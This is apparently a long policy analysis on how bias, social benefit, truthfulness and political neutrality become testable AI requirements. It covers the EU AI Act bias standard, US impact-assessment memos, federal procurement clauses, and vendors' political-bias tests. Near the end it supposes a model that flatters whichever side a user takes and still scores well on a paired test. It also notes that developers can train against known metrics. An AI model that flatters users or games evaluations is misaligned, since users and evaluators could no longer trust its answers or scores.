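The official summary of the draft's scope, in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". On that wording, what a company wants from its system also helps determine what counts as bias. The scope extends to bias that comes from the algorithm's design, which goes beyond Article 10's focus on data.

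Setting the tolerance in advance prevents a provider from measuring a nine-point gap and then deciding that ten points is acceptable. But a provider that computes the metric throughout training will know roughly what the formal test will measure, and can set the tolerance just above that figure without breaking the order of steps.

A stricter feature of the draft is that the provider must show that its system is acceptable and cannot presume so until a test proves otherwise. Suppose a provider tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points, and its résumé screener selects 50% of 1,000 men and 46% of 50 women. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, since a four-point gap with so few women could easily be chance. But the data are also compatible with a true gap of up to about 16 points (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), so the provider has not shown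 that the gap is within its tolerance. It would need data on about 230 women, with the same selection rate, to show that. Under Ferrara's test, the 50 women would be too few to settle the question, whereas under the draft the uncertainty apparently counts against the provider.

The result still depends on the tolerance the provider picked. At 20 points, the original 50 women would have been enough.

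Providers must test their data and their systems' outputs, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended. For the résumé screener, the output is the score or shortlist, and the outcome is who gets the job. If a retailer's managers trusted the software when it rejected women but overruled it when it rejected men, the required tests would miss this.

Some disparities also appear only in use. Napolitano describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that in France Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisements did not target either sex. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminatory in February 2025, as did the French equality regulator that October. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected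 the French decision and argued that its algorithms look for the people most interested in what is on offer. Annex III covers systems that target job advertisements. If such a system learns from users' clicks, a test on sample data before launch might not reveal how it will later distribute the advertisements.

Of the five parts of a testable requirement, the draft outlines the subject of the measurement but leaves the test data, the metric and the pass mark largely to the provider. Each provider in effect writes its own requirement, which engineers can train against because they know the metric and the pass mark from the start. But one vendor might limit the gap in selection rates to 5 points while a competitor limits the gap in wrongful rejections to 15, and both could comply if they justified their choices. A customer comparing the two products would learn little from knowing that both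 met the standard.

### Providers as their own judges

For most high-risk systems, the provider also judges whether it has complied. Article 43 sets out how a provider must demonstrate compliance before selling such a system. For the uses in Annex III other than biometrics, the provider checks its own procedures and documents and signs a declaration. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, normally need approval from an outside assessor called a notified body. But a biometric provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may assess itself, so each standard cited in the Official Journal may reduce the number of outside checks. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often involve outside assessors.

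Napolitano points out that a provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even if Annex III lists its use. The provider must document that conclusion, and the authorities can ask to see the documentation. But the Act treats any Annex III system that profiles individuals as high-risk, so a tool that ranks job applicants by their personal histories would have difficulty using this exemption.

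National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can inspect the documentation later. The 2026 amendment confirms that equality bodies can obtain it through those authorities, so an equality body could read a bias profile without suing anyone. Rejected applicants have no such right, and cannot find out beforehand which metric the provider chose, what biases it found or what it considered acceptable. Unlike New York City, which makes employers publish their ratios but sets no minimum, the EU draft would make providers set a limit without requiring them to publish it.

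Once the Commission cites a bias standard, an authority that objects to a generous tolerance will have to overcome the presumption of conformity. It could attack the justification in the bias profile, for example by showing that the provider set the tolerance at 20 points only because its model was at 18. The presumption applies only to the AI Act. A woman whom the screener rejected could still sue under equality law, where following a technical standard would be useful evidence for the defence but would not defeat her claim by itself.

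### The delay of 2026

The high-risk duties, including Article 10, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any standards for the Act. CEN and CENELEC had already tried to save time by giving fewer people a say at the end of the process. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that in October 2025 their Technical Board, which steers their standards work, allowed drafts that pass the public enquiry to be published without a formal vote. The board also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the drafts.

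The EU's legislators then postponed the duties. According to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* from Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, an earlier version of the amendment would have begun the countdown to the duties only when standards or similar support became available, with December 2, 2027 as the latest date for Annex III systems. The final version sets fixed dates: December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

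Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Parliament's announcement of the deal, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, likewise says the postponement would ensure that the necessary standards and support were in place.

The fixed dates take away the standards committees' power to delay the law. Under the earlier version, a slow committee could have delayed the law until the final deadline, and companies with members on the committee would have had a reason to be slow. Now the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready, so a late standard hurts the providers who hoped to rely on it.

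The timetable for the bias standard, prEN 18283, is tight. The draft on quality management opened for comment on October 30, 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the Commission cited the finished standard 349 days later. If the bias standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it in September or October 2027, between seven and eleven weeks before the duties begin. Bias is more contentious than quality management, so the standard could easily miss the start of the duties. A provider could prepare from the draft, but the final text might change.

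Systems on the market before December 2, 2027 are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The postponement extended this exemption to products released during 16 more months. A retailer could use a résumé screener first sold in November 2027 for years without the duties applying, though retraining the model might count as a significant change.

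### Private committees and political choices

The main objection to this arrangement is that it leaves a political decision to the members of JTC 21, who do not answer to voters as Parliament and the member states' governments do. Whether an employer may wrongly reject qualified women more often than qualified men, and by how much, is a question about whose interests count. *Standardised bias?* reports commentators' view that the committee lacks the legitimacy to settle such questions by itself, but may never reach consensus among groups with opposing interests, because experts have not settled how to detect and reduce bias. The draft avoids this dilemma by letting providers choose, which gives the decision to the party with the most to gain from a lenient answer.

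Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, also criticised the process, complaining to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot see its members, agendas or minutes. The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it held that the public interest requires their disclosure. The Commission answered that these principles do not yet apply to a draft, because it has no legal effect before citation. That is a fair reading of the cases, but it gives the public a right to see the text only after the committee has made its choices. The public enquiry is the only earlier opportunity to see it.

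The Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of standards and is working to increase civil society's part in them. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

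The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". Companies are also the main users of the standards. The Commission adds that AI providers could not take part if it applied the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups. A similar argument supports letting each provider choose its metric. JTC 21 is writing one standard for hiring, lending, education and much else. A lender learns which of its borrowers repay, while an employer may have only managers' reviews. A single metric would probably work badly across all these uses, and people who know a sector are the most likely to notice that its data cannot support a particular test.

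This reply is convincing about how to measure inequality but much less so about how much to accept. An engineer can work out that a test needs 230 women, but has no special authority on whether the tolerance should be 5 points or 20. The need for sector knowledge also does not mean that companies must set the limit themselves. Colorado's insurance regulator, for example, proposed its five-point trigger only for life insurers.

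If the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards, Article 41 of the AI Act similarly lets the Commission write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

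## Social benefit as a weighing test

"Social benefit" leaves open who should benefit and by how much, whereas a duty to be fair at least suggests comparing how a system treats different groups. Lawmakers often use phrases like "social benefit" to explain why they are acting, but seldom to impose duties. When benefit does appear in a duty, someone usually has to weigh it against the harm the system does.

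Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing", as quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). No court could decide whether an agency had promoted enough flourishing. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act lists "societal and environmental well-being" next to fairness among its non-binding principles. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for how federal agencies operate, issued memo M-25-21. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), states that agencies "must lean forward" in adopting useful AI for the good of Americans, a requirement that an official could satisfy with almost any AI purchase.

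### The unfairness test

The best-known American weighing test limits the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over unfair business practices. The commission used to ask, among other things, whether a practice was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. In the late 1970s it considered banning television advertising aimed at young children, and in 1980 Congress barred it from basing such a rule on unfairness. That December the commission wrote to two senators to explain how it would interpret "unfair" in future. Under the test in that letter, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

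Congress made these three conditions law in 1994. Section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018) bars the commission from calling a practice unfair unless the practice meets all three. The commission may treat established public policies as evidence, but they may not be "a primary basis" for its decision. It therefore cannot condemn a practice simply for being contrary to the public interest.

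North Carolina's courts kept the kind of unfairness test that Congress was trying to avoid, a list of adjectives. Sawchak (2012) complains that judges usually cannot explain why a practice does or does not fit them, and recommends that the state adopt the federal test of whether consumers could have avoided the injury.

The commission applied its test to AI in a 2023 complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed innocent customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. The commission does not ordinarily count distress alone as substantial injury, but being searched or refused service is more than distress. Customers could hardly avoid the risk, because Rite Aid had not told them about the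 software. The commission had to weigh these harms against the benefit of fewer thefts, which might also have kept prices down.

The commission objected to Rite Aid's use of facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, such as testing its accuracy first, rather than to facial recognition as such. The benefit of that practice was mainly the money Rite Aid saved by skipping the safeguards, which is much easier to outweigh than the benefit of catching thieves. Defining the practice this way did much to decide the case. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. No judge weighed the harm against the benefit, and neither side had to quantify the harm of a wrongful search.

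The commission must prove that a practice is unfair, so doubt about whether its benefits outweigh its harms favours the company. Rules on impact assessments can reverse that burden by requiring whoever wants to use a system to show beforehand that it is worth using. The commission also has a separate power over deception, which matters more when a chatbot gives false answers.

### Two memos on federal AI

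The Biden administration applied a weighing test to federal agencies' use of AI. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to document its expected benefit, its potential risks and the quality of its data. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* explains that the agency should not use the system if the benefits did not outweigh the risks after it tried to reduce them. National Law Review adds that an independent evaluation had to check the balance.

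M-24-10 therefore required benefits to exceed risks but gave agencies no unit for measuring either. An agency weighing staff hours saved against the chance of wrongly denying someone a pension had no guidance on how many hours would outweigh one wrongful denial. According to JD Supra, agencies had until December 1, 2024, to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI system, unless they could justify an exception. M-25-21 replaced the memo only four months later.

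The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents memo M-25-21 as introducing a single category of "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much of the earlier policy remains, including agencies' AI governance boards and Chief AI Officers. Agencies must still write an impact assessment. It must support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", compare that benefit with existing processes, and summarise costs and any savings. It must also cover potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, along with plans to reduce them.

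M-25-21 does not require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and records any concerns. An official then reads the comments and signs to accept the risk. An agency must stop using a system if it has not carried out the required practices or cannot properly reduce the risks. If it has carried out the practices and properly reduced the risks, it may deploy the system even if the risks outweigh the benefits.

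Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describes both memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures. The change between them shows that a government can keep most of a procedure while removing the rule that decides the outcome. One can defend the removal on the grounds that officials who must show that benefits outweigh risks, without common units for comparing them, will tend to conclude that they do. A signature at least identifies who made the decision, but it is a weak check when the signer's colleagues want the system and the public cannot read the comments.

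Chief AI Officers also have conflicting duties. They must promote AI within their agencies, and the White House calls them "change agents and AI advocates". But they set up the process for independent review, and they can waive the required practices if following them would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. They must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and agencies must normally publish a summary of it. FAS warns that agencies with little money or technical staff, including some whose systems most affect poor people, may struggle to build their own safeguards.

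### California's lost prohibition

California's privacy statute directs the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules requiring businesses to weigh the benefits of using personal data against the risks to consumers, "with the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing" if the risks are greater (quoted in CPPA, 2023).

The agency first proposed making that goal a binding rule. Under CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), a business "must not process personal information" for a covered activity if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The final rules, in force since January 2026, drop this ban and only repeat the statute's goal. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the change as a clarification.

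Under the text published by CPPA (2026), a business must conduct a risk assessment before it uses automated technology for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. The business counts benefits to itself, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public, whereas the FTC's test gives no direct weight to a company's own profit. California's list of possible harms goes well beyond what most people would call privacy and includes unlawful discrimination, lost economic opportunities, stigma and distress. The CPPA set no units or method for comparing benefits with harms, but it does not let a business describe a benefit as vaguely as "improving our service".

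Someone who helps decide whether to go ahead must approve the assessment. An executive must later attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business conducted it, but not that the benefits outweighed the harms. The agency or the attorney general can require the business to submit the full report within 30 days. That report must cover the purpose, the data, the safeguards and whether the business will proceed. The agency dropped the duty to document the benefits and harms "to simplify implementation", so a complete report may contain no record of the weighing.

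Colorado dropped compulsory impact assessments from its AI law, but its separate privacy rules are stricter than California's about weighing benefits against risks. The version of those rules in ANA (2024) requires an assessment that "demonstrates that the benefits of the Processing outweigh the risks" that remain after safeguards.

### The EU's list of risks

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The duty now starts in December 2027 for high-risk uses such as these. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the deployer to describe the specific risks of harm to the people affected, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs.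 The deployer does not have to count benefits, so it has nothing to weigh the risks against. Any weighing probably happens in the separate assessment that EU data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data, which must consider whether the use is necessary and proportionate.

The deployer sends its assessment results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the EU's AI Office, though the European Commission was still preparing guidelines with a template in November 2025. The duty applies to the first use of a system, and in similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The deployer must update the assessment if circumstances change. Article 27 does not forbid deployment after a bad result. The Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million also omits Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends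 on national law.

The 2026 amendment lets deployers cross-reference their data protection assessment instead of repeating it. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, calls the whole amendment a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". The delay seems a more serious loss than the cross-references, which mostly save copying.

### Two assessors and one fraud model

Suppose a US agency pays a benefit of $150 a week and is considering a model that would flag 15,000 households a year for fraud investigation. The agency would suspend their payments for six weeks while staff checked each claim. In a trial, 20% of the households the model flagged were claiming wrongly, so the agency expects to find 3,000 wrongful claims a year and to suspend payments to 12,000 innocent households. Fraud detection of this kind is presumptively high-impact under M-25-21, so the agency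 needs an assessment. It asks a finance officer and a welfare officer to write one each.

| | Finance officer | Welfare officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payments stopped or recovered | $18.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Staff and software | −$4.0 million | −$4.0 million |
| Harm to innocent households | −$0.6 million | −$14.4 million |
| Balance | +$13.4 million | −$9.4 million |

Each wrongful claim costs the agency $6,000. The finance officer counts all of it, while the welfare officer counts half, because people have often spent the money by the time the agency asks for it back. The finance officer also estimates that each innocent household loses only about $50 in interest and bank charges, because it eventually receives the $900 it missed. The welfare officer puts the harm at $1,200, because some households that live on this money will borrow at high rates or fall behind on rent, and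 a few will lose their homes.

The result depends most on the price assigned to a wrongful suspension. If the finance officer accepted only the lower recovery figure, the balance would still be $4.4 million in favour, but accepting only the higher harm figure would make it $0.4 million against. Neither officer is being dishonest, and no rule sets the price. They could also disagree about the baseline. Both compared the model with doing nothing, but the agency might otherwise investigate 15,000 households at random. If 3% of those were claiming wrongly, the agency would suspend 14,550 innocent households, 2,550 more than with the model.

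A total can also hide who is harmed. If households with limited English are 10% of recipients but 30% of those wrongly suspended, 3,600 of them lose their payments, but neither officer's balance changes. Such disparities are realistic. In testimony on the draft of M-24-10, Upturn described "pronounced racial disparities" in the models that the US tax authority used to select people for audit, and said testing had found ways to reduce them.

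Under M-24-10, the agency could have used the model if it relied on the finance officer's figures, but not if it relied on the welfare officer's. Under M-25-21, it could file either assessment and go ahead once an official had accepted the risk. California's rules would not apply because, as CPPA notes, the state's privacy act generally does not cover government agencies. A European agency would have to record the risk of wrongful suspension and the groups most exposed to it, but not the $18 million. The two officers might write almost identical European assessments, since they disagree about prices, not about what could go wrong. But those assessments would not settle whether to use the model.

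The exercise is more useful for improving the plan than for approving it. Suppose the agency kept paying households while it investigated them. It would pay another $2.7 million to wrongful claimants, and each innocent household would lose perhaps $100 worth of time answering questions. The net benefit would then be $10.1 million using the finance officer's recovery figure and $1.1 million using the welfare officer's. Both officers could approve the new plan without agreeing on a dollar value for a missed rent payment.

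### Training towards a balance

Once somebody has fixed the prices, engineers can build the weighing into the system. Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that a household is claiming wrongly, G the gain from stopping a wrongful claim, H the harm of suspending an innocent household, and K the cost of an investigation. An investigation is worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × H + K,

which is the same as

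p > (H + K) ÷ (G + H).

Suppose K is $200 and the agency suspends payments during checks. With the finance officer's prices, the threshold is 250 ÷ 6,050, so the agency should investigate anyone with more than a 4% chance of claiming wrongly. With the welfare officer's prices, the threshold is 1,400 ÷ 4,200, or 33%, so the welfare officer might approve a smaller programme that investigated only the most suspicious cases. Once an assessor had supplied the prices that the law left out, a developer could train a model to meet the requirement by computing the balance on past cases throughout training and keeping the version that did best.

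Much of the balance also depends on decisions outside the model. The agency cuts the harm to an innocent household from $1,200 to $100 by continuing payments during investigations, without changing the model. A company that sells a general-purpose language model to thousands of customers cannot know how each will use it or how much a mistake will harm the people affected. For such a model, the weighing can guide mostly each customer's decision about whether to deploy it.

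M-25-21 encourages agencies to make sure that vendors have not trained on the agency's test data, because a trial before deployment is informative only if the households in it are new to the model.

California requires a business to weigh risks and benefits before it uses personal data to train a system that it intends for significant decisions, or for purposes such as facial recognition. The 2024 draft would also have covered data used to train generative models, but the agency removed generative models from the rule. The assessment concerns the use of people's data, so a business could complete it without setting any target for how the trained model should behave. If the business then supplies the system to another business, such as a lender, for significant decisions, it must give that business the facts it needs for its own assessment.

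## Truth and neutrality as conditions of federal purchase in the United States

A government can also write value terms into its contracts when it buys AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires the language models that the US government buys to be truthful and politically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned these conditions into instructions for agencies, and the agencies turned the instructions into contract clauses. Officials changed the wording at each step, and the agency that writes contract terms for much of the government eventually dropped most of the neutrality condition.

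### The two principles

The order directs agency heads to buy only large language models (LLMs) "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires an LLM to be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis. The LLM must also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

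The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires an LLM to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses" to promote "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The neutrality principle combines the two tests that divide Texas and Illinois. Its ban on encoding judgments depends on the developer's intent, while its requirement that the model be a neutral tool concerns the model's behaviour, although the word "manipulate" suggests a purpose. If a model leans left only because of the newspapers in its training data, its developer has not broken the ban, but it is unclear whether the model still counts as neutral.

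The exception for judgments that users can see allows companies to comply through disclosure. Suppose a company's system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) tells the model to present rent control as bad policy. If the company publishes the prompt where federal employees can readily find it, it has arguably complied with the ban, although the model's answers are just as slanted. The order also instructs OMB to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

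The order's opening section gives three examples of bias. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. An engineer would need a different test for each. The images of the Founding Fathers were historically false, so a tester could check them against the historical record. The refusals were unequal treatment, which a tester could detect by submitting the same request for each race. The nuclear answer is a moral opinion about a hypothetical, so a tester could not use facts to refute it.

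Each new contract for an LLM must require compliance with the principles. If an agency ends the contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

### The budget office's memo

OMB issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. It covers any LLM that an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies need not apply the memo to free open-source models but should still check them against the principles.

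An agency must request at least four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, known risks and benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

Large developers mostly publish the first three already. None of the four has to include a test of political neutrality, so an agency that requested only the minimum might have to judge a model's neutrality from documents such as a use policy and a tutorial.

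Agencies may request more information, depending on how they plan to use the model. The memo's optional list covers training activities that affect factual accuracy, system prompts that govern answers on disputed questions, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) to find bias. It also covers the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, for which OMB gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. Vendors may have to disclose training done abroad and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulations, which could include changes made to meet the EU AI Act.

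OMB tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label may also help the government bring claims under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly bills under a false claim of compliance, if the falsehood was material to payment. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government's label is relevant to materiality but does not settle it. A company that certified its model as neutral would therefore want good records of its basis for doing so.

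Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, including a process for staff to report violations. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it. The order has no expiry date, so agencies could still have the duty after the guidance expires.

M-26-04 sets no metric and no pass mark. Of the five parts of a testable requirement, it settles only who judges. Each agency judges for itself, so two agencies could read the same documents and disagree. OMB had little choice, because the order required it to avoid "over-prescription" and to give vendors latitude. That instruction is defensible, since there was no agreed measure of neutrality in 2025 and a bad one would have bound every vendor. But in effect the memo requires documents about neutrality, much as Colorado's 2024 law required documents about discrimination.

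### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy (2026) implemented the memo in an acquisition letter of May 8 with the same title. The letter covers contracts in which AI is a predominant function, but not yet the management contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories. Its contract clause binds subcontractors at every tier.

The clause defines neutrality more exactly than the order does. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The definition does not mention DEI, and the word "systematically" suggests that a tester should look for a pattern across many answers rather than one bad answer. Users can still request a particular perspective.

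On truth, the contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, which resembles a duty of care. On neutrality, it promises a result, since it "will ensure" that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any viewpoint. The two duties conflict if read literally, because a model that gives the age of the Earth as 4.5 billion years disadvantages the view that it is 6,000 years old. Contracting officers will presumably ignore such cases, but the clause contains no standard for deciding which ones to ignore.

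The contractor must run documented tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible. It must recheck its compliance every year and give the department a summary on request. The clause is unclear about an important point, which is who writes the tests. It refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean that the contractor writes the tests for the department to approve or that the department defines them itself. A vendor that prefers to write its own tests could rely on the first reading.

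If the department reasonably finds a material failure, it sends a written notice and sets a period for the contractor to fix the problem at its own expense. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. A large contractor may worry most about its performance history, since agencies consult it when awarding other work.

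The letter also tells contracting officers to put "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" into their solicitations. It gives no figures, so the person buying each system has to supply them. For a tool that summarises equipment manuals, a team of engineers could write questions with known answers and require the tool to get 95% of them right. The letter does not tell contracting officers to set a threshold for neutrality.

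### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, so its wording reaches more vendors than the Energy Department's. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and a second on June 17. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the second draft was stricter on the principles because it no longer limited the contractor's duty to "commercial efforts". It was more lenient on enforcement, because a contractor would owe removal costs only after receiving a specific written notice and failing to act on it (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

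GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then issued the final clause as a "class deviation", a policy that departs from its existing regulations and applies before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agentic systems and LLM-enabled document tools among the products the clause covers, as long as the model handles government data.

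| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that the model follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers to factual questions accurate and objective |
| Neutrality | No manipulation for "dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No manipulation for "ideological dogmas", without an example | No ban on partisan judgments |
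| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Capped, and only after notice and a failure to fix | At most 25% of the affected order |

The final wording of the GSA's AI acquisition policy for new contracts mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the principles (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

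GSA kept the right to run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Contractors no longer have to promise neutrality, but an official can still test a model for it and suspend the model. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the shorter clause was less open to political abuse than the drafts but still left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

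The March draft would have let GSA test with its own benchmarks and keep the questions and methods secret. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted GSA to use "widely available evaluation methods." Secrecy keeps vendors from simply training their models to answer the test questions. But a vendor that knows neither the questions nor the method cannot tell what it is supposed to build and cannot contest a bad result. GSA could avoid both problems by publishing its scoring method and some sample prompts while keeping the test questions secret.

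The final clause also requires a contractor to report within seven days any material change that materially increases output bias. To comply, the contractor needs a way to measure bias and a standard for how large an increase is material. GSA supplies neither, so each contractor will probably rely on the tests it already runs.

The government's most public break with an AI supplier had a different cause, the limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of its Claude models. The administration told agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the March draft just after this "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft would have banned systems that refuse a government request because of the vendor's own policies. Terminations would in any case be a poor measure of the principles' effect, because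 an agency that thinks a model is slanted can choose another bidder or let the contract lapse.

### How developers measure neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published political bias tests before OMB's memo. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 prompts, ranging from neutral to politically charged, on 100 topics. One of its models graded each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias.

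Anthropic's test, published that November, used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair cover the same subject from opposing political positions, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model being tested had helped equally well with both. By this measure Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic also reported how often each model refused and how often it acknowledged opposing arguments.

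OpenAI's 0.01% and Anthropic's 89% for GPT-5 are compatible because OpenAI's figure is a share of all real traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, while Anthropic tested only political requests. A vendor could truthfully put either number in a bid, and a contracting officer who saw only one would get a very different impression of the model from an officer who saw only the other.

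The tests can also differ on what counts as neutral behaviour. A model that enthusiastically supports whichever side the user is on would score well on Anthropic's main measure, because it treats both halves of each pair alike. Only the separate measure of opposing arguments would reveal the problem. The same model would score poorly on OpenAI's test because it amplifies users' views and covers only one side. A federal helpdesk would probably prefer OpenAI's standard, but the model might suit a speechwriter who has to prepare both sides of a debate.

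Even within one method, the choice of score can change the result. Suppose a tester runs 500 pairs of requests on two models. Model A gives the left-leaning request the better answer in 30 pairs and the right-leaning request the better answer in 18. Model B favours the left-leaning request in 40 pairs and the right-leaning one in none. Model A is even-handed in 90.4% of pairs and Model B in 92%, so with a pass mark of 91%, B would pass and A would fail. But all of B's lapses run in one direction, whereas A's split could be chance, since a fair coin tossed 48 times would produce one at least as uneven about one time in nine. Model B is therefore the problem under the Energy Department's wording, which concerns systematic favour.

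A grader model does the scoring, so either score would be practical to compute throughout training. A developer could train its model to meet a neutrality requirement as soon as a buyer chose the topics, the metric and the pass mark. Choosing the topics is the hardest of these, because someone has to decide which questions have two respectable sides. "Taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall" make a fair pair, but "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" don't, because a model that argued equally well for both would fail the truth-seeking principle.

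### Who defines neutral

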